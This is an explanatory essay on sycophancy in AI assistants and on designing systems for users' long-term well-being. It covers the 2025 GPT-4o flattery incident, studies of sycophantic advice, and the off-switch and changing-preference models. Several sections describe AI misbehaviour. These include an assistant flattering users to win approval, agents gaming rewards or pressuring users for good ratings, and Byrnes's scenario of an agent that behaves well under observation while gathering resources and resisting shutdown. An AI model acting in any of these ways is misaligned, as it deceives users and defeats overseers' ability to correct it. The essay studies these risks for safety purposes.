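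Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user without justification. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call it a predictable result of this kind of training, because raters reward supportive replies and the assistant learns to be supportive by endorsing whatever the user has said.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how its assistant ChatGPT, which then ran on a model called GPT-4o, became noticeably more sycophantic in April 2025. OpenAI trained its models on several reward signals at once, which covered whether replies were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written principles and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the assistant's memory of past conversations and fresher training data.

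Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company doesn't give the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than an agreeable one, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeable one 0.3 higher. If the main signal makes up 90 per cent of the reward, the candid reply scores 0.15 higher overall, and with β at 0.1 the assistant is candid 82 per cent of the time. If the two signals count equally, the agreeable reply scores 0.05 higher, and the assistant is candid only 38 per cent of the time.

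OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, chat and personality | Generally good, but none of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly about direct harm by malicious users |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Experts trying the model by hand | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

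OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and the experts' unease, and it went with the users. The trial was a poor guide because it measured ratings, preferences and usage. These are much the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to win, so a model that had learned to flatter would have passed easily.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

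OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the user trial looks good. It also promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That should catch flattery that people tire of, but someone could stay satisfied for years with an assistant that always takes their side. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so it's still unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much from the combination of changes.

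### Whether people benefit from advice they like

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. The researchers varied whether the assistant had a safety-oriented prompt, whether it gave concrete advice and whether it had the person's details. They questioned everyone again two to three weeks later, and about 95 per cent replied.

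About 76 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60 per cent in the control group, which also received some advice from the assistant. Giving the assistant the person's details raised the figure from 74 to 78 per cent. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent followed the advice.

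The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09) than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. In every group, about 6 to 8 per cent of people got clearly worse on a short test of depression or anxiety, so the average doesn't seem to hide a harmed minority.

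This is good evidence that people act on an assistant's advice, although it relies on their own reports. It is weaker evidence that the advice was useless, because one conversation can hardly change a career in three weeks. Everyone in the trial also talked to a chatbot, so the result shows only that talking about a problem did no more good than talking about hobbies. The researchers had also built a filter that removed harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one harmful reply.

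*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. But checking the reasons only protects people who can tell good ones from bad ones, which is harder when the bad ones are flattering.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 leading models for flattery, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers of the forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases. In one example quoted by The Decoder, the poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while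 GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a sycophantic or a critical assistant. The table shows how far the sycophantic version moved people's answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical one.

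| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these effects. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic assistant more, with some describing it as "objective" or "honest". They were also 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

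The replies that made people less willing to apologise also earned better ratings, which is the most troubling result for anyone who trains on approval. However, the experiments only compared assistants that endorsed with assistants that disapproved. Without a neutral version, they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right and owed no apology. "Dependence" here means a stated wish to come back after one session, not an inability to manage without the assistant.

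Approval and quality sometimes coincide. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' replies above the most popular Reddit advice for effectiveness and warmth. But the same experts preferred GPT-4o to its successor GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. So expert raters may be better than ordinary users at noticing flattery, and still prefer the more flattering reply on other measures.

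Making a model somewhat less sycophantic is technically easy. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team made a model more critical by telling it to begin its reply with "wait a minute". A company that did this might lose users to a more agreeable competitor, so Cheng's team wants regulators to require tests for sycophancy before a model is released.

### A mode trained for long-term well-being

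Anderson and colleagues argue that every provider should offer at least one easily available opt-in mode trained and tested to promote long-term well-being. The ordinary mode would stay as it is for coding, summaries and similar work, where people can judge a reply immediately.

In the new mode, the provider would ask willing users, days or weeks after a decision, whether they regretted it, saw their situation more clearly or had made progress towards their goals. Users would also choose the assistant's role. A *concierge* does what the user asks, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with them, and a *coach* challenges them. If the assistant pushed back, it would briefly give its reasons, based on the user's stated goals or on the evidence, and the user could overrule it, change the goal or switch modes.

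One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the comforting answer is that the other person is probably busy. No single answer is a mistake, and a rater who saw only one would approve. Over several weeks, though, the answers can keep her from admitting that the other person isn't interested.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) lists other harms that ratings don't record, including weaker skills and less patience with other people. It mentions a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise slowly eroded. The paper doesn't attribute such effects solely to training on approval. It also cites evidence that AI companions can reduce loneliness for people who already have some friends. A provider that surveyed its users only about regret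 would miss the specialists' problem, because people don't usually regret losing a skill until they need it.

### Crediting one answer for a result months later

Suppose a woman talks with her assistant 60 times in three months and then reports that her life is going better. The assistant may have helped, but so may her new job, her sister or the weather. Even if the assistant made the difference, someone has to work out which of its several hundred replies helped. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. HeartSteps, the walking app, had a mild version of it because its prompts wore people out over days.

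Randomisation offers a partial solution. A provider could have the assistant raise the other person's point of view in half of all conversations about conflict, then compare users' regret three months later. If regret has a standard deviation of 2 points out of 10 and this habit lowers it by 0.1, the comparison needs about 6,300 respondents in each group. With one user in ten answering the survey, the provider would have to contact around 126,000 people. A large company could do that, but it would learn about only one habit, and only from the minority who reply. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, so the version tested would often be out of use by the time the three-month results arrived.

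Anderson and colleagues set out three kinds of signal, at increasing cost:

- **Signs within a single reply** that psychologists link to later well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another perspective. These are cheap, but someone must first check that they really predict better outcomes.
- **Forecasts of the outcome**, from a model that has studied many complete conversations and their results.
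- **Whole conversations compared by their results**, so that the training favours those that ended in less regret. This needs no guess about which reply mattered, but the results take months to collect.

Suppose a model predicts, on a scale of 0 to 10, how clearly the user will see her situation in three months. It predicts 5.0 before the assistant's first reply, then 5.6, 5.2 and 6.0 after the next three replies. Those replies receive credits of +0.6, −0.4 and +0.8, the changes in the forecast. Because the credits add up to the total change of 1.0, the assistant gains nothing overall by raising the forecast and then letting it fall, but it can still gain from wrong forecasts. If people who sound cheerful at the end of a chat tend to do well later for other reasons, the forecasting model will reward cheerful endings, and training will again encourage something close to flattery.

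Somebody must also decide when to measure. A man who leaves a miserable but well-paid job may be worse off after three months and much better off after two years. An assistant rewarded at three months would learn to advise people like him to stay, but waiting two years would make learning very slow. Anderson and colleagues accept that such surveys are noisy and could threaten privacy, so they want the surveys to be voluntary and brief. They reply to critics that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, and that nobody checks how this affects people's lives over the long run.

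### Goals written in words

Companies can also state in ordinary language how an assistant should treat people, and train it to behave that way. Laukkonen and colleagues describe one method, in which a model criticises its own replies against written principles and the results serve as training data. The principles can include behaviour that users wouldn't reward, such as telling them they are wrong.

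*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026 version) sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave. It says Claude should give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", and not only to what she wants at the moment. Claude should avoid flattery, and shouldn't encourage people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her programming. The document also says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, and it counts moralising and paternalism as forms of disrespect. It doesn't treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

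OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. When OpenAI presented the February 2025 version, it put more emphasis on users' control. OpenAI's instructions rank first, followed by those of the developer who builds a product on the model and then the user's, but developers and users can override most of the guidelines. The assistant should help people "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise an August 2026 revision, which clarified what the assistant should do when a user's question rests on a false or unsupported premise and added guidance on suitable relationships with teenagers.

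Anthropic and OpenAI both want frank assistants that leave decisions to the user. Anthropic includes users' long-term interests in its definition of helping them, while OpenAI's summary gives users more say in what counts as help.

Neither approach settles many actual cases. Suppose a woman with £30,000 in savings tells her AI assistant that she is leaving her job on Friday to open a bakery, and asks for a menu and a plan for the opening week. The figures she pasted in show a loss of £5,000 a month for the first year, so her money would run out after six months. Concern for her long-term interests is a reason to mention this, but respect for her decision and Anthropic's dislike of unnecessary warnings are reasons to simply write the menu and plan. A sensible adviser would probably do the work and point out in a sentence or two that her money would last six months. It is less clear what the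 adviser should do if the money would last eighteen months, or if she has said that she doesn't want to talk about money.

Here the model's own judgement fills the gap, as Askell and colleagues intend. They prefer judgement to strict rules in most cases, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also think a bad rule can have wider effects. For example, a model that had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. They acknowledge that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. They keep a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous requests.

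This makes the trade-offs hard to see. Unlike the Oralytics penalty, "appropriate weight" isn't a number, and nobody can tell from it when the assistant will bring up the savings. A provider could find out by running the bakery conversation a thousand times, with savings that last from one month to two years, and noting where the assistant stops mentioning money. OpenAI has begun to collect difficult prompts that test how well its models follow each principle, and Anderson and colleagues want providers to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update.

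Written principles also don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o. OpenAI rewarded consistency with the Spec, but it also rewarded users' approval, among other things. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to their document. And if a model judges which replies fit the principles, training can amplify its small biases, just as it amplified the raters'. If the judging model slightly favours cautious wording, for example, training could produce an assistant that hedges nearly everything.

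### When an assistant may resist a user's wishes

An assistant that aims at people's long-term good will sometimes disagree with what they want now. Critics call this paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good. The charge is serious when the adviser is a company that has hundreds of millions of users and knows very little about most of them.

An assistant can sometimes resist a user without being paternalistic. If a man wants help reading his wife's private messages, the assistant can refuse for her sake. If the baker has misread her own spreadsheet, correcting her gives her information and leaves the choice with her. Resistance is also easier to defend when the user asked for it, as when a runner chooses an AI coach and it questions her third rest day in a row.

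The remaining case is a well-informed adult who wants something unwise within her own life and hasn't asked for anyone's opinion. Askell and colleagues would let the assistant voice its concern and then do as she wishes. If it won't do all or part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly do the work badly. This openness matters a great deal because if the assistant wrote the baker a deliberately discouraging plan and presented it as its best work, it would be steering her without her knowledge, and she couldn't overrule it.

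Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by offering users choice, explanations and an override. These safeguards deal fairly well with open disagreement, but less well with influence that users don't notice. An assistant affects people through what it mentions first and what it leaves out, and a user has no reason to override a reply that seems neutral to her. The override also doesn't change the assistant's objective. If the provider has decided that less regret means a better life, a user who values boldness more than peace of mind can reject each piece of advice without learning why the assistant keeps urging caution. Anderson and colleagues therefore want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for. They also concede that defaults and labels can steer people even when the mode is optional, and that someone should audit these too.

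Supporters of the mode reply, with good reason, that training on approval also steers people. Cheng's participants came away more certain that they were right and less inclined to apologise. They had not agreed to this and mostly didn't notice it. If influence is unavoidable, it seems better to aim it at something the user would endorse and to tell her about it. Critics can answer that influencing people deliberately is different from doing so as a side effect. A company that has permission to pursue people's long-term good also has a financial incentive to decide that this includes buying a subscription.

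Making the mode optional limits both that danger and the benefit. People who like having an assistant take their side are among those with the most to gain from a candid one, and they may be the least likely to turn it on. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became colder. If a provider made the candid mode the default instead, many people would stay in it only because they never changed the setting, so their ability to override it would be little evidence that they had agreed to it.

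An override can also defeat the user's purpose. Suppose a man chooses the coach because he wants to stop sending angry messages to his former wife. At midnight he wants to send one, switches to the concierge and gets help with the wording. A provider could let him choose in advance to have any switch away from the coach take effect the next morning. He, not the company, would set this rule, and he would still make the final decision. But if he had calmly changed his mind about the coach that evening, the delay would hold him to a decision he no longer agreed with.

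## Letting the system revise its goal while it changes the people it serves

An assistant trained on ratings or written principles keeps the same goal until its makers retrain it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a chapter written for an MIT Press book, proposes a system whose goal would change as it learned. David Silver worked on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped to found the field of reinforcement learning.

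### A reward that the user adjusts

Silver and Sutton expect the most capable agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. They object to training on ratings because the agent then can't discover good plans that raters don't appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, such as resting heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. People's reports can be grounded too, as when someone eats a cake and says it was good. An expert who approves the recipe is only predicting that result.

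A single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, so they suggest combining several:

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network turns the incoming data into one number, based for instance on her heart rate, sleep and steps. This number is the agent's reward.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to raise it.
4. From time to time the user says how satisfied she is, and the network changes which signals it uses and how much each one counts.

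The agent therefore optimizes for the measurements, while the network adjusts them to increase the user's satisfaction. A few ratings could guide a lot of learning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network starts by scoring each option as thousands of steps plus hours of sleep. A walk at five in the morning gives the user 10,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep, for a score of 16. A lunchtime walk gives her 8,000 steps and 7.5 hours, for a score of 15.5, so the agent recommends the early walk. After a week she is exhausted and rates her satisfaction at 3 out of 10. The network then doubles the weight on sleep, which raises the early walk's score to 22 and the lunchtime walk's to 23, and the agent switches to lunchtime. The HeartSteps researchers, by contrast, had to revise their app's goal by hand between versions.

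Silver and Sutton count a revisable goal as a safety advantage. They argue that bad reward functions can "often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". In the thought experiment where an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet, they expect that signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened. They compare this with the way people set goals for one another and change those goals when someone games them. They also point out that a system that never learns can go wrong when the world changes, as in a pandemic. Finally, they note that real-world trials take time, which may slow an AI's self-improvement.

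They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own also give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that stop reasoning in human ways may be harder to understand.

The early walks were easy to correct because the user felt the harm within days, could trace it to the walks, and recovered after a few good nights' sleep. If the agent had been slowly wearing out her knee, she might have kept rating the agent 9 out of 10 for years.

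### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful agents will probably learn from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that this plan for controlling them would fail.

He begins with ways an agent could game its reward. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can raise it by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward counts sleep, the agent can drug the user. A powerful enough agent could force her to exercise all day and prevent her from switching it off. Including her satisfaction in the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could pressure her into giving good ratings or exploit the way the software records them. The GPT-4o update was a mild case of a system winning approval through flattery.

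An agent may also fail to pursue the reward its designers wrote. The reward arrives only after the agent has acted, so the agent compares plans using a learned estimate of how much reward each would bring, called a value function. Training keeps this estimate close to the true reward in familiar situations, but the two can diverge in new ones, and an inventive agent will keep finding new ones. Byrnes sees the same thing in people. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug even though it would be very rewarding, and some alcoholics take disulfiram to make drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function. We admire this in a person, but it would worry anyone relying on the reward function to control an agent. The true reward normally corrects the estimate after the agent acts, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself onto other computers or rewritten its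 reward.

Engineers handle both problems today by watching the agent, switching it off when it misbehaves, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and to yield impressive products, but to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the engineers' intervention and work around it. Such an agent would behave well under observation while it gathered resources and made itself hard to shut down. There might be warning signs first, such as a clumsy attempt to hide something, but he fears that engineers would train away the visible behaviour and believe they had fixed the problem.

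Byrnes doesn't think the adjustable network changes any of this. He imagines one that combines 100 signals and argues that every possible combination in this "100-dimensional snake pit" would make a powerful agent dangerous, so it hardly matters how well the network chooses among them.

That claim is too strong for most present systems. An app that can only send messages can't drug anyone, and giving more weight to sleep was an improvement for the woman with the early walks. Gaming would still occur on a smaller scale, as when the walking app earned credit for washing-up. Byrnes's claim becomes more plausible as the agent gains more ways to act, but even then he supports it mainly with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function someone writes down. If nobody has written one he can't fault, that is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that no safe function exists,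 and Byrnes thinks one probably does.

### How much depends on a new kind of agent

A language model picks up many human habits, including kindness, from the text it learns to predict. Byrnes therefore accepts that such a model seeming nice is some evidence that it is nice. An agent that got nearly all its motivation from reinforcement learning wouldn't start with those habits. Watching people queue for ice cream would teach it what they want and how queues work, but wouldn't give it any reason to care whether they got their ice cream. Byrnes concludes that such an agent would be indifferent to people by default, and would pretend to care whenever that helped it achieve its goals.

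So his prediction of callous agents that fake kindness depends on the agents being unlike the language models he had in mind in April 2025. His point about gaming is more general, and he noted even then that language models showed a small but growing amount of it as developers gave them more reinforcement learning. If he is right about the cause, the more a developer relies on that training, the less reassuring the model's human habits are.

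Silver gave a partial answer on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that a system with the overall goal of human well-being, and an understanding of people's signs of distress, would change course as soon as its paperclips began to upset them. He added that "we're not there yet" and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. His answer works if the agent treats distress as a reason to stop, but Byrnes worries that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress might suppress the signs.

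A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested a more promising reply. Developers may have to solve reward gaming anyway to build extremely capable agents, in which case the tools for alignment would arrive along with the capabilities. Byrnes answered that companies would fix flagrant lying and cheating, because they can see it and train against it. The two disagree about whether those fixes would also work on cheating that an agent conceals.

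Another option is to reward the agent only for short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, so that it gains nothing from long-term schemes. Byrnes agrees that this might help. But it gives up long-term planning, which Silver and Sutton regard as a main attraction of these agents. A fitness coach can hardly work without such planning.

### A system that is unsure what people want

A different approach, called an *assistance game*, treats the user's satisfaction feedback only as evidence of what she wants, whereas Silver and Sutton's scheme maximises it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind this approach: the system's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Such a system would gain nothing by forcing a user to press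 "satisfied", because a forced answer is no evidence of her preferences.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to work out when a system would let a person switch it off. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the system off.

Suppose a health assistant is deciding whether to sign its user up for a month of morning classes. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the classes being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to their being worth −10.

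- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it asks and she never makes mistakes, she allows the classes when they are good for her and stops them when they aren't, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The assistant does better by asking, even though it already thinks the classes are probably a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general result: if the person always chooses what is best for her, the system never does worse by leaving its off switch working than by choosing an alternative, and it does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

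The system has a reason to leave the switch working because her choice to press it depends on what the action is worth to her. If she pressed it at random, the system could learn nothing from her choice and would no longer have that reason.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether the classes are good or bad for her. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

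If she errs 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5. At 40 per cent it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, so the assistant should ask only if *e* is below 0.4. In this example the limit is always the probability that the action is bad, so the assistant should defer as long as she makes mistakes less often than it would by going ahead.

| Assistant's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who never errs | Asking is better if she errs less than |
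|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

Sometimes a system should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also consider people who err mostly over small matters. In their formula, the probability that the person allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes (here e is the mathematical constant, not the error rate). With β at 5, she is wrong about 12 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45 per cent when only 1 point is. An assistant that was 60 per cent confident would then ask her about the classes but not about which song to play, which seems sensible. However, people may also misjudge high-stakes decisions because they are complicated,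 such as choosing between cancer treatments, and the assistant would then have the least reason to ask about the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the system might hold and any pattern of human error, and proves that the system's choice depends on just five statistics.

The table also shows why deference may not last. The more the assistant learns about its user, the surer it becomes, and the fewer mistakes she can make before it stops asking her. This is fine if its confidence is justified, but if it has misunderstood her, it will become harder to correct while still wrong. Designers can't avoid this by making the system permanently unsure, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a system does most good when its uncertainty matches the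 evidence it has, and that extra uncertainty reduces the benefit more when the system has more actions to choose from.

In their model, the system learns what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. They also point out that a system that could learn this in other ways might do better to disable the switch, study her, and then decide for itself. The model also assumes that the system aims to satisfy her preferences, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to train such a system.

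### When actions change what people want

Assistance games usually treat a person's preferences as hidden but fixed. But preferences change, and a system that talks to someone every day can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover such changes. Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell worked on both this paper and the off-switch paper.

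In the usual model, the reward for an action *a* that takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′ is *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). Carroll and colleagues write it as *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. An action can change θ as well as the world. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times, and someone has to decide which scores count.

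One of their examples is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When tired, Diana rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. A nudge energises her, and she then rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, even when judging times when she is tired. If the trainer leaves her alone, she is tired again. The table scores two policies over ten rounds, with Diana tired at the start.

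| Policy | Scored by tired Diana | Scored by energised Diana | Scored by what she wants at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge every time | −1,000 | +1,000 | −100 + 9 × 100 = **+800** |
| Never nudge | +100 | −1,000 | **+100** |

Diana's preferences when she is tired conflict completely with her preferences when she is energised. Going by what she wants at each moment favours nudging, but only because the first nudge turns her into someone who likes nudges.

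The result also depends on how far ahead the trainer plans. Over two rounds, nudging scores 0 and leaving her alone scores 20. Over three rounds, nudging scores 100 and leaving her alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where one action changes the person permanently, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change her if the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original person ever could.

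Short-term planning causes a different problem. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps showing clickbait because it gets more clicks now, even though it makes people trust the recommendations less later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. A developer therefore can't remove all bad influence just by changing how far ahead the system plans.

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same scores. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a recommendation system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would want the recommendation system to leave Bob alone. Because the scores are identical, no formula based only on them can allow one and rule out the other. The designer has to judge separately which changes are good for people.

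This is a serious problem for correction by trial and error. If the network in Silver and Sutton's proposal learned from Bob's weekly satisfaction ratings, it would get one bad rating and then only good ones. Bob's complaints were supposed to correct the goal, but he would have stopped complaining.

### Eight possible standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding whose scores count. The last column applies each of them to Diana's ten rounds.

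| What the system tries to satisfy | Main faults | What the trainer does |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please | Nudges |
| Her preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objections, so almost any influence can pay | Nudges |
| Her preferences at the start | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown | Leaves her alone |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | Can't help her to improve on those preferences, and may still influence her badly | Leaves her alone |
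| Her preferences at each moment, with no change allowed to how they would have developed | Rules out good influence, and often everything else | Leaves her alone |
| Her preferences now, looking one step ahead | Permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable | Leaves her alone |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it | Depends on which Diana the designer prefers |
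| All her possible preferences, allowing only policies that none of them scores below doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies | Leaves her alone |

Many existing systems resemble the first two rows. A recommender that maximises clicks over time serves whatever the user wants at each moment. A chatbot trained on ratings serves what people want at the end, because they judge a reply after it has affected them.

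Carroll and colleagues show that a system can change someone's preferences even when its goal is to satisfy the ones they started with. That goal seems safer because the system apparently gains nothing by changing them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and he doesn't care whether it makes him happy. An assistant that served that ambition would push him to write, even after he had come to hate it. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, it would keep him one by pulling him back whenever he began to lose interest. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because he would still ask for the same thing.

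The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows influence only if every version of the person would accept it over having no system at all. A language tutor might meet that standard for someone who was always going to be glad to know some Spanish. The trainer doesn't meet it, since even one nudge in ten rounds would leave tired Diana 110 points worse off. Carroll and colleagues accept that the standard is often too cautious. Here it would rule out all nudging, which would make the trainer useless.

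In these deliberately simple examples, the designer already knows how every version of the person would score every action. Real systems would have to estimate those scores, which is harder. Several of the standards also depend on what would have happened without the system, which is difficult to specify for a recommender that has to show people something.

Even so, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Parents and teachers, for example, change what children want all the time. The researchers also suggest letting people score changes in themselves. Diana could say that she is happy for a trainer to make her keener on exercise but not to make her anxious about her weight. This would give the designer information that her scores for individual nudges leave out. It wouldn't settle everything,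 since these scores might also depend on whether she is tired or energised when she gives them.

### How small nudges can narrow a person's choices

A system can also change people gradually, without pushing them towards anything bad. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among four options, such as hobbies, that are equally good in the long run. Outside events randomly raise and lower how much the person values each one. After 10,000 choices without any AI, the person was still choosing all four about equally often.

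The researchers then added an AI that recommended the option it estimated the person valued most. Each recommendation also made the person value that option slightly more, by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. The AI was truthful and its estimates were accurate, but over the 10,000 steps the person came to choose one option almost every time.

A rough calculation helps explain how such a small nudge can matter. Random changes largely cancel out. If each one moves a value up or down by 1, the total after 10,000 steps is typically about 100, the square root of 10,000. Nudges of 1/200, all in the same direction, add up to 50 over the same 10,000 steps. Each nudge also goes to whichever option is already ahead, which makes that option more likely to receive the next one.

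Mitelut and colleagues found that an AI could favour some options even without influencing anyone. In a simpler simulation, a simulated person chose at random among four options, which paid 1 every time, 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time or 100 once in a hundred times. All four paid 1 on average, but an AI that kept a running estimate of each option's value from recent results ranked them first 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively. The option that paid 100 usually looked worthless because it hadn't paid out recently. A career adviser that learned this way might tend to steer people away from ambitious, risky plans that were just as good on average.

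They tried two remedies for the narrowing. An AI that knew only the person's original values slowed the loss of options but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option kept all four in use. The researchers call this result trivial because the limit directly forbids the harm.

They would prefer the system to measure people's freedom and protect it as a goal separate from reward. They define a person's agency at time *t* as the sum of the values of the goals still open to her:

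*F*ₜ = Σ *f*(*g*ᵢ,ₜ)

Adding up the value of a person's goals can hide a loss. If she has four hobbies worth 5 each, and one rises to 20 while the others fall to 1 each, the total rises from 20 to 23. Mitelut and colleagues therefore apply a penalty factor to any goal whose value has declined. But as they write it, the factor multiplies the value that remains, so a hobby that falls to zero incurs no penalty. Applying the factor to the amount lost would fix this. They also acknowledge that no system could calculate the effects of its actions on everyone's future goals, and suggest checking those effects against basic human rights as a more practical first step.

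The simulation is much weaker evidence about people than about the mathematics. The simulated person never gets bored, has no friends with other hobbies, and can't decide to ignore the AI. Some narrowing is harmless or even good, as when someone gives up three hobbies because she has come to love the fourth. A model with four options is far too little evidence for Mitelut and colleagues' claim that the outcome is catastrophic for humanity's future.

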